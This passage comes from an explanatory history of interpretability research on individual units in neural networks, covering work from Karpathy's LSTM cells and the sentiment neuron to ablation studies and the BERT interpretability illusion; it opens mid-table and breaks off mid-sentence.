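| 20 preceding characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
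| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

On *War and Peace*, a recurrent network (a GRU) had an error of 1.077, compared with 1.195 for the 20-character model. If these errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the GRU gave the correct character a typical probability of 34%, and the 20-character model gave it 30%. The best LSTM was almost as good as the GRU. The recurrent networks were also smaller, at no more than 11 megabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for the 20-character model.

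The difference may not all come from memory beyond 20 characters. The recurrent network may have won partly by making better use of the last few. The first two rows show that the counting model did no better on *War and Peace* with 20 characters than with seven. In a text of 3.3 million characters, most longer strings are too rare to count usefully. Karpathy and colleagues themselves called the overall comparison weak evidence, adding that the method for handling rare strings had been designed for words.

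Results for individual characters are better evidence. In the novel, line breaks came about every 70 characters, so a model limited to the last 20 characters usually can't determine how long the current line is. The LSTM predicted line breaks distinctly better. The quotation mark was also among the ten characters where its advantage was greatest. In the Linux code, its largest gains included those on closing brackets, closing braces and white space.

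Karpathy and colleagues ran a more direct test on closing braces. In C, a pair of braces encloses a block of code, and the two can be tens or hundreds of characters apart. The researchers grouped the closing braces in the test text by their distance from the opening brace and compared the average probability each model gave them. The LSTM was only slightly better at distances up to 20 characters, where both models could use the opening brace. Its advantage then grew up to a distance of about 60 characters.

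In the 2015 version of *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, the advantage slowly decays beyond that distance. In the workshop version, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2016) describe it as roughly constant and suggest that the LSTM may have trouble keeping track of braces over longer distances. Either way, the network used information from well outside the 20-character window, but its predictions did not keep improving over distances as long as those for which the best individual cells stayed on, so a cell that follows one long quotation doesn't guarantee that the network handles long distances well in general.

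The LSTM learned to use more of the preceding text as training went on. Karpathy and colleagues compared its predictions with those of small networks that received only the last one, two, three or four characters. At first the LSTM behaved most like the one-character network, then like each of the others in turn. Karpathy's samples from a network learning *War and Peace* had shown a similar progression from short patterns to longer ones. After 100 training steps, the network wrote random letters with spaces between them. By step 500 it spelled short words such as "we" and "his", and by step 1,200 it was using quotation marks and longer words. This fits the idea that a quotation cell first works on short quotations and later generalizes to long ones, but nobody tracked how a quotation cell developed during training.

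Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate any of these cells. They showed that some cells track quotations and line positions, and separately that the network predicts quotation marks and line breaks better than a model with a short window. The network probably relies at least partly on these cells to make those predictions, since it is hard to see why training would maintain such a precise signal if the network did not use it. But the same information could also be present elsewhere in the network.

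Karpathy and his colleagues trained the networks with dropout, which is a reason to expect that other cells held copies of the information about quotations. A network that kept all of this information in one cell would have lost it whenever dropout switched off that cell's output. A simple test would have been to fix the quotation cell at its "outside" value in the middle of a quotation and check whether the probability of a closing mark fell.

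### The remaining errors and the doubt about scale

Karpathy and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of their best LSTM on *War and Peace*. They counted an error whenever the network gave the correct character a probability below 50%, as it did for 140,000 of 330,000 characters (42%). They then removed the errors in stages, at each stage taking out those that a particular improvement could have prevented.

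| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| A counting model using at most the last nine characters was right | 18% |
| The word had already appeared in the recent text | 6% |
| The word was rare in the training text | 9% |
| First character after a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Punctuation, and errors with no clear pattern | 30% |

The shares depend on the order of removal, because one error can belong to several types. Some errors in the largest group are unavoidable, since nobody can predict exactly which word a novelist will choose next. The 18% is more clearly a failing of the LSTM, which had long-range cells but did not use all the useful information in the last nine characters.

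The smallest group reveals the most about memory. In the sentence "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", the first "Mary" is hard to predict, but the second should be easier. Karpathy and colleagues found that if the LSTM failed to predict a name the first time it appeared, it almost always failed the second time, in nearly the same way. It could keep track of an open quotation for 230 characters, but it had not learned to reuse a name from earlier in the same sentence. The LaTeX and Linux samples had shown the same weakness.

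A network with one twenty-sixth as many weights made 184,000 errors. Of the 44,000 errors that the larger network avoided, 36,000 were of the first type, which a counting model with a short window could also have avoided. The numbers of other errors hardly changed. Karpathy and colleagues took this as some evidence that further progress might need new designs and not just larger networks.

That doubt rested on a comparison between two tiny networks, both trained on a single novel, and it proved too pessimistic about size. Language models grew from about a million weights to many billions, learned from vastly more text, and became able to reuse names and facts from many pages earlier. But their design changed as well. Modern language models are mostly transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier parts of the text. Karpathy and colleagues had proposed something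 similar as a remedy for the "Mary" errors, so they were right about what was missing. Sutskever and colleagues had made the opposite guess about size in 2011, suggesting that "brute force alone" might be enough for much better predictions, given millions of units and billions of connections.

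## Units for sentiment and grammatical number, 2017 to 2019

Karpathy and colleagues had only observed their cells. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups overwrote such units or switched them off and measured how the network's behavior changed. The best-known cases are a unit that encoded the sentiment of a review and two units that encoded whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural.

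### A unit that follows the mood of a review

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a character-level network with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, which combines an ordinary LSTM with the design that Sutskever and colleagues used in 2011. One pass through the reviews, about 38 billion characters, took a month on four GPUs. The researchers chose reviews to see whether predicting characters would also produce a good representation of sentiment, meaning how favourable or unfavourable a text is.

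OpenAI researchers froze the network, ran labelled reviews through it and recorded the values in all 4,096 memory cells after the last character of each review. They then trained a linear classifier, which labels a review positive if a weighted sum of those values is above a cutoff. A penalty on large weights pushed the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

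A threshold on this one unit correctly labelled 92.30% of the test reviews in IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Half the reviews are positive, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%. A classifier using all 4,096 units scored 92.88%. If the errors were evenly divided between positive and negative reviews, the single unit had a hit rate of about 92% and a false-alarm rate of about 8%, much better than the 53% and 13% estimated for the cat unit. But it only had to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and nobody reported how it responded to text that expresses no opinion.

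The unit's value changed as the network read, shifting sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of sentences. In a complaint that nearly all of something "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no feeling. The unit therefore did more than respond to emotive words one at a time.

Sentiment units also appeared in other training runs. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second network, whose best unit scored 92.42% on IMDB. The researchers chose that unit using separate validation reviews, which avoids a problem with the cat unit, which Le and colleagues had chosen and scored on the same examples. Puri, Kirby and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia cut the training time from a month to four hours by using 128 GPUs (*Large Scale Language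 Modeling*, 2018). Sentiment units appeared in Nvidia's network and in another independent copy, though with the sign reversed, so that high values went with bad reviews.

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why training to predict characters produced such a unit, but they offered two guesses. The first was that sentiment probably helps with prediction, since a review that has been positive so far is more likely to continue with "love" than with "waste". This explains why the network would represent sentiment, but not why it would do so in one unit. The second guess was that the LSTM's gates may favour storing a property in a single cell because they act on each cell separately. This resembles the explanation for why AlexNet's features lined up with its units, and nobody had tested either directly.

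The choice of training text also mattered. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Their own network, trained on product reviews, did less well on Yelp's reviews of businesses, which cover topics like hospitality and location that product reviews don't. Trained on all the labelled Yelp reviews, a classifier using the network's 4,096 units scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of short word sequences.

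### What a classifier can do without the unit

Radford and colleagues suggested that the one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment, because the other 4,095 units added only 0.58 percentage points on IMDB. But the small gain doesn't show that the other units lacked this information, since they may have duplicated what the one unit held.

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers on Radford and colleagues' network with and without the sentiment unit. Besides IMDB, they used three collections of short texts: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and customer reviews of products.

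| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of some 1,800. On the short texts, the unit alone trailed the full set of units by about 3 points, compared with 0.8 on IMDB, the only collection for which Radford and colleagues had reported the unit's separate score.

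Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers for SST, each on 100 units picked at random. Most of them beat the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including that unit, so nearly all of these classifiers lacked it. The comparison is a little unfair, because each classifier could fit 100 weights and the sentiment unit had only one. But it does show that information about sentiment was spread widely through the network, so a distributed code for much the same property existed alongside the sentiment unit's local code.

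They also added one word to the end of every test text. Adding "Wonderful" reduced the full classifier's accuracy on SST from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to what it would score by calling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and a single "Wonderful" barely changed the accuracy on them, but ten reduced it to 50.30%.

This is a serious flaw in the classifier, but it is weaker evidence against the unit. The classifier used the values of all 4,096 cells at the last character, and Donnelly and Roegiest did not report how the sentiment unit alone fared with the added word. When they averaged each cell's value over the whole text instead, accuracy on SST stayed at 89% with either word, so much of the problem came from using only the final state. The result also suggests that the network represents the tone of the last few words rather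 than the sentiment of the whole review. Recent tone is probably more useful for predicting the next character, and Radford and colleagues described the unit as an estimate of *local* sentiment. In most reviews the recent tone matches the overall sentiment, so the unit can classify reviews well while following only the recent tone.

### Whether the network itself needs the unit

Despite these results, the sentiment unit may have been important to the network's own predictions, because Donnelly and Roegiest tested only whether an outside classifier needs it. They ran every review through the unmodified network, then deleted the unit's value from the list they gave to the classifier. The classifier learned new weights for the remaining 4,095 values. The network's output layer had no such chance to adjust, and it might have relied heavily on the value that the classifier could replace.

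Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step and had the network generate reviews. With the unit at +1, it produced lines like "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money, although some of these reviews also included praise, such as "Great little item."

The negative samples are more informative than the positive ones. The training data contained over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, so many of the network's reviews would probably have been favourable even if the unit had not been fixed. Radford and colleagues published only a handful of samples, did not score them and did not hold any other unit fixed for comparison. Still, the negative samples would be hard to explain if the unit had no effect on what the network wrote.

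An effect of this kind shows that the output is sensitive to the unit, but not that the network normally relies on it. Holding a unit at an extreme value through a whole review puts the network in a state it may never reach by itself. Researchers face the same difficulty with current language models, where they usually look for sentiment in a direction across many units, as in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports that small pushes along a sentiment direction changed a model's judgements of sentiment more than pushes along any of 50 random directions did. It concludes that the model is sensitive to the direction but may not normally rely on it.

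The researchers could have tested whether the network relied on the sentiment unit by holding that unit at a neutral value while the network read ordinary reviews, then measuring how much worse it predicted the next character. Neither group reported doing this. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) describes a related test of emotions in a large language model. Switching off the two to four top-ranked units in each layer sharply weakened the model's internal signal for an emotion, and switching off as many as 128 weakened it little further. The test measured the signal inside the model, not the text the model would have produced.

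*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) tested overwriting more systematically, in LSTMs trained to translate United Nations documents from English into five languages. (The lead author is Anthony Bau, not the David Bau of *Network Dissection*.) The paper reported units for position in the sentence, verb tense, and being inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. Across 15 networks, the best bracket unit had an F1 score between 0.37 and 0.76, so these units were informative but far from perfect detectors.

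Anthony Bau and colleagues then overwrote units while an English-Spanish network translated, and counted how often the grammar of the translated word changed as intended. Overwriting a single tense unit turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best success rates were 37% for number (singular or plural) and 21% for gender, both with five units overwritten. Overwriting more units did not help. They suspected that the network spread number and gender over more units than it did tense.

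An LSTM unit's output normally stays between −1 and 1, but they set the unit to −20 to change the tense in one French example and to −50 in a Chinese one. Such examples show that a unit can change the translation, but they provide little evidence of its role in ordinary translation.

### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, directly tested whether a network's own predictions depend on particular units. They studied grammatical number, in which English verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to match "boy", although the nearest noun is "cars". To predict the verb correctly, a network therefore has to store the subject's number and keep the number of "cars" from replacing it.

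The network was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues gave it the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verb forms, such as "greets" and "greet". An answer counted as correct if the right form was more probable, so guessing would score 50%. They generated 600 sentences from short word lists for each combination of sentence structure and number, and also tested the network on a collection of natural sentences.

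They then ablated all 1,300 units one at a time and repeated the tests. Only two units, 776 and 988, both in the second layer, consistently brought the network down to around chance on the hardest sentences when removed.

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy…" | 100% | little change | little change |
| "The boys near the car…" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
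| "The boy near the cars…" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the cars…" | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| "The boy near the car…" | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.)

Removing unit 776 impaired the network only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 impaired it only on those with singular subjects, so Lakretz and colleagues named them the plural unit and the singular unit. Removing either unit had little effect when the verb came right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues compared the two to grandmother cells, though a unit that is active for every singular subject is much less selective than one that responds to a single person.

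The last row weakens the case for the singular unit, because removing that unit made little difference on natural sentences. Lakretz and colleagues took this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences, since a natural collection mixes many kinds of sentence. Another possible explanation is that the network has a default answer. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found that an LSTM language model relies strongly on default reasoning when it handles agreement. A network that defaults to one number without other evidence would mainly need to store a signal for the other number.

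### How the network stores the number

Lakretz and colleagues also recorded the gates of their two units as the network processed thousands of sentences. For the singular unit and a sentence like "the boy near the cars greets", the sequence was roughly this:

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears out the old value. The input gate opens and lets in a new one, which is negative.
2. From "near" to "cars", the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays almost shut. The cell keeps its value, and "cars" cannot overwrite it.
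3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value reaches the output layer.

With a plural subject, the input gate of the singular unit stays shut at the first step, so the cell does not store the signal. The plural unit does the reverse. The only exception to this scheme was that the input gates stayed partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

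The stored value affects the verb through the unit's weights to the output layer. The singular unit's weights to singular verbs have the opposite sign from its weights to plural verbs. Suppose the unit outputs −0.8 and its weights are −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet" (these weights are invented for illustration). The unit adds 1.6 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.6 from that of "greet". After the softmax, this multiplies the ratio of the probability of "greets" to that of "greet" by about 25.

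But something has to control the gates, because the cell must hold its value until the right verb arrives, however many words come first. To find units that might do this, Lakretz and colleagues tried to predict from the network's activations how many phrases were still unfinished at each word. A weighted combination of units predicted this well, and a small group of them had unusually large weights. Ablating that group hurt performance more on most of the difficult sentences than ablating random groups of the same size.

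One of them, unit 1150, had an activation that rose at the subject, stayed positive until the main verb and then dropped abruptly, even when another noun and verb came in between. Its connections to the number units suggest that it controls when they update. Its weights to their forget gates were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and its weights to their input gates were 16 and 7 below. While unit 1150 is positive, the number units therefore tend to keep their stored values and ignore new input. When it turns negative after the verb, the effect reverses and they can store the next subject's number.

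The evidence for unit 1150 is less complete than the evidence for the number units. Its activations and weights are consistent with a controller, but ablating it alone did not consistently reduce the network's performance to chance, so other units presumably help control the gates.

The network also had a second, distributed code for number, which explains why it still handled short sentences after the ablations. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the subject's number from all the cells except the two number units. In sentences like "the boy near the cars", the classifier worked well until the second noun and then predicted the opposite number, because the other cells had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun. The researchers found ten such units, and ablating them together significantly reduced accuracy on the easy sentences. These short-range units may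 also cause some of the network's mistakes, since the long-range units almost always encoded the right number even when the network predicted the wrong verb.

This is the strongest case for single units from the period because several kinds of evidence support one another. Ablating a unit changed the network's own predictions, with no outside classifier to compensate, and harmed performance only on sentences where the unit should matter. The gates and output weights showed how the unit worked. The main results also held in networks retrained from different starting weights. The distributed code alongside the two units resembles the one Donnelly and Roegiest found for sentiment, but here the ablations showed what the units and the distributed code each contributed.

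### Sentences that need two numbers at once

If only a couple of units can hold grammatical number over a distance, the network should have trouble with a sentence like "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers." It has to store the plural of "boys" until "know" while also storing the singular of "father" until "watches". The long-range units are already storing the plural, and the short-range units are unreliable once "tree" comes between "father" and its verb.

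Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They first checked that Italian networks had the same mechanism, using an existing network and 19 others that differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of the 20, the gates of the most important unit followed the same sequence as in English.

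These networks, however, depended less on single units. The most important unit in the original Italian network, number 815, stored both singular and plural, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, removing this unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75%. Removing a single unit did not bring accuracy down to chance in any of the 20 networks. For plural subjects, that took two units on average. Removing still more lowered accuracy to around 10%, which meant the networks chose the singular verb nearly every time. They defaulted to the singular, and the long-range units mainly overrode that default. A few units also carried gender over a distance, but the networks had no clear default gender.

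The networks failed on the nested sentences as predicted. When the two subjects differed in number and other words separated the inner subject from its verb, the networks got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They tended to give it the number of the outer subject, as expected if they had stored only that number. They did better than chance on the outer verb, although it was further from its subject. They also did better than chance on the inner verb when it came right after its subject, where the short-range units could help.

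The researchers gave similar sentences to 61 Italian students and asked them to spot agreement errors. Like the networks, the students did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they stayed just above chance on the sentences where the networks fell below it, and moving the inner verb further from its subject did not significantly increase their errors. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network had a long-range store for one grammatical number and a short-range code that could sometimes supply another, but no general procedure for nested sentences.

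## Tests of whether selective units detect reliably and are needed, 2018 to 2021

Lakretz and colleagues found their number units by ablating each unit in the network and checking whether performance fell. Researchers who studied image networks had usually picked out the most selective units and assumed that the network needed them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* and found little support for it.

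### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind trained three kinds of image-labelling network. The smallest labelled handwritten digits, an 11-layer network sorted the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, and a 50-layer network labelled ImageNet photographs. They scored each unit with the index that compares its mean activation for the category that activates it most with its mean activation for all the others. The index runs from 0, for no difference, to 1.

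They first measured how much each network depended on its units in general. They fixed units at zero one after another, in random order, and plotted the remaining accuracy. The resulting ablation curve falls early if removing a few units is enough to lower accuracy.

The accuracy curves fell much earlier for networks that had memorised their examples than for networks trained on true labels. To force memorisation, the researchers had shuffled the labels of some training sets, so that a network could get those images right only by memorising them. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst, so heavy dependence on single units was a sign of poor performance on new images.

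Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it. The correlation was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The ImageNet network gave a similar result. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying such units, or generating images to maximise their activation, could be misleading.

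They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for the categories that the network was trained to output, not for features such as lamps. In a network trained to classify scenes, a unit that responds perfectly to lamps could score low on their index, because lamps appear in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel lobbies.

### Damage to single categories

The earlier experiments had also measured the damage only across all categories together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured it for each category separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50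 points.

Both groups can be right, because overall accuracy is averaged over all categories. A loss of 50 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by less than 0.14 points, which is easy to overlook.

When Zhou and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer one at a time, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy in at least one category by over 10 points. The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so this needs a comparison. They made one by rotating the layer's axes, as in *Network Dissection*, and ablating the rotated directions. Accuracy in the worst-hit categories fell less than it did when units were removed. The categories affected by removing a unit also made sense, such as fountains and hot springs, in addition to waterfalls, for the waterfall unit.

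Removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in accuracy on its worst-hit category but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, a smaller drop in overall accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports, from separate experiments, that some units mattered to most categories, some to particular ones and some to none.

How much a single unit matters also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing any one unit impaired recognition of any category far less, and far fewer units matched a nameable concept. Dropout apparently spread the information over many units.

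In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues went on to remove units in groups from VGG-16, a scene network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each category, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt performance. They ranked the units using training images and tested the group removals on new images, which avoids the flaw in the cat unit's score. The table gives the results for ski resorts. The middle column shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, in a test weighted so that guessing scores 50%.

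| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Averaged over all categories, removing a category's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

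So this network relies mostly on a few units to recognise each kind of scene. The evidence that these units have to be concept-like is weaker, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 for their importance and not for matching a concept. But they did find that units among the four most important for many categories matched concepts better than units that were important for one category or none.

### Switching trees off and doors on

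Bau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that produce images. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random numbers into pictures and learns to make them hard for a second network to tell from unlabeled photographs. A "tree unit" in a generator is active before the picture exists, so it can't be detecting trees, but it may help draw them.

The researchers took a generator trained on photographs of churches and chose the 20 units in one layer whose activation best matched the position of trees in the finished pictures. When they fixed all 20 at zero, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the generator filled in plausible walls and windows. The damage was specific to trees, but nearly half the tree area survived, so other units must also help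 to draw trees.

They then did the reverse with 20 door units, forcing them to a high activation at a chosen place in the picture. Doors appeared on buildings, especially on top of existing windows, in a size and style that suited the building. Hardly any appeared in the sky or on trees. The door units could prompt a door, but the later layers still determined whether one appeared and what it looked like.

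Single units in these generators were less reliable than the groups. In a generator of kitchen images, a threshold on the best window unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would have a large window. Some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive.

### A butterfly unit by several measures

Ablation can show that a network uses a unit, but not how reliably the unit detects anything. Gale and colleagues examined 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using only images that the network labelled correctly. No unit met their strict standard for a local code. How selective the monarch butterfly unit (fc6.1199) appears depends greatly on the measure used.

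| Measure | Result for unit fc6.1199 |
|---|---|
| Precision on the 60 images that activate it most | 98% |
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Monarchs among those 60 images | 59 of 1,241 (5%) |
| Monarchs that do not activate it at all | 72 of 1,241 (5.8%) |
| Best value of hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.82 |
| Images above that best threshold that are not monarchs | over 99% |

This unit counts as a monarch detector by the criterion Zhou used in 2014, which requires a precision above 75% on the 60 images that activate the unit most. Gale and colleagues call that a mischaracterisation, because images of monarchs produce activations across the unit's whole range, including zero.

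The hit rate of 5% is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, however, because only 60 images are above that threshold. Even a perfect monarch detector could have found at most 60 of the 1,241 monarchs, or 4.8%. A fairer test is the share of monarchs that activate a unit more than any non-monarch image does. A local code would score 100%. The highest score in the network was 8%, for another monarch unit. The test is very strict, because a single odd picture among some 720,000 can sharply lower the score, but even allowing for that, the best unit was far from a local code.

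A unit can have a high selectivity index without reliably detecting any one category. One unit scored 0.93, slightly higher than the butterfly unit, although the 100 images that activated it most all came from different categories. This can happen because most images don't activate such a unit at all, so a few strong responses can raise one category's average far above the rest. Another unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top images was orangutans. Morcos and colleagues used this index, so some of the "selective" units that turned out not to matter may not have been selective in any useful sense. However, they found much the same with a second measure, mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several categories.

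### How much of the 99% comes from rarity

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict each other. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a measure called informedness, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one, so 0.82 is good. Yet at the very threshold that gives this score, almost everything the unit picks out is something other than a monarch. (Gale and colleagues call the 99% a false-alarm rate, but it is 100% minus the precision.)

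Both figures can describe the same unit because monarchs are rare. They are one of 1,000 categories and made up about one in 581 of the images tested. Suppose the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 8%, which gives an informedness of 0.82. The next table keeps these rates fixed and changes only how common monarchs are.

| Monarchs in the collection | Images above the threshold that are not monarchs |
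|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 581 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

Most of the 99% is therefore due to how rare the target is in the collection. The unit's own contribution is a false-alarm rate of several per cent, which is too high for such a rare target. With a hit rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.16% for even half the unit's detections to be right.

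The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The unit's activation was zero for 72 monarch images, so its hit rate can't exceed 94.2%. With an informedness of 0.82, its false-alarm rate is then at most 12.2%. At those maximum rates, 98.7% of the images above the threshold would not be monarchs, rather than over 99%. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

Rarity also explains why two groups described similar units so differently. Bau and colleagues called one of VGG-16's units an airplane detector because a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of non-members correctly rejected. The butterfly unit, which Gale and colleagues refused to call a detector, scores higher on this measure, at 91%. The comparison slightly favours the butterfly unit,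 because its network had learned from labelled monarchs, while VGG-16 had never received a label for airplanes.

Units like these are poor detectors by themselves, but a network can still get accurate answers by combining them. If three units each had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be above their thresholds for 73% of monarchs but only 0.05% of other images. Requiring all three would raise the precision in Gale and colleagues' collection from about 2% to 71%. Real units tend to share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

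Gale and colleagues grant that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that one reasonable standard would be for a unit to have, at some threshold, more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They interpret fc6.1199 as responding to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. They consider this compatible with Zhou and colleagues' ablations, since removing such a unit would still hurt recognition of its category most.

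### What people saw in generated images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether activation maximisation gives a better idea of what a unit responds to. For each of 3,299 units, they used an image-generating network to make 100 pictures that strongly activated the unit. At least five people judged whether the pictures in each set had an object, animal or place in common. Shared colours and textures did not count.

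| Layer of AlexNet | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, units whose top image fits the name people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The network's designers assigned each output unit to a category, so these units can be used to check the method. About 41% of them did not reach 80% agreement, so the method misses many units that do represent an object. Even with a generous allowance for these misses, few hidden units had pictures that people could interpret as objects.

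When people did agree on a name for a hidden unit, the name usually did not fit the photograph that activated the unit most. Everyone saw dogs in the pictures generated for one unit, and its top photograph was a retriever, but its selectivity index was highest for computer monitors. A recognisable generated picture is therefore poor evidence that a unit is selective.

### Why some small networks learned fully selective units

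Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had earlier found units that did meet the strict standard. For *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained small recurrent networks as models of human short-term memory, and some units became perfectly selective for a letter or a word. In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2016), one unit was selective for the letter "j".

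These units developed only when a network had to hold several words at once. When the networks learned words one at a time, none appeared. Bowers and colleagues explained this by the "superposition catastrophe", the same kind of interference that Hinton and colleagues had described with chimpanzee and onion. Take four words, each stored as a pattern over the same four units:

- cat = 1100
- dog = 0011
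- sun = 1010
- hat = 0101

"Cat" and "dog" together activate all four units, and so do "sun" and "hat", so the network can't tell which pair it is holding. If each word has its own unit, the two pairs activate different units and there is no confusion. (The later idea of superposition, about storing more features than units, is a different one.)

AlexNet labels one image at a time and never has to hold two answers at once, so on this account it doesn't need a local code. The account might also help explain the LSTM number units, which had to preserve one noun's number while the network read other nouns. But Gale and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that the difference may come from size, since Bowers's networks were tiny compared with AlexNet. They also point to reports of very selective units in image generators, where the superposition catastrophe should not arise.

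### One BERT unit, three meanings

A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on which collection of sentences the investigator searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in Google's language model BERT. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the activations of 768 units in its last layer at a marker that stands for the whole sentence.

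The sentences that most activated unit 221 differed depending on the collection of text searched. Among questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In one collection of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Searching only one of these collections would have given a clear but wrong idea of the unit.

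To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

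The researchers give three reasons for the illusion:

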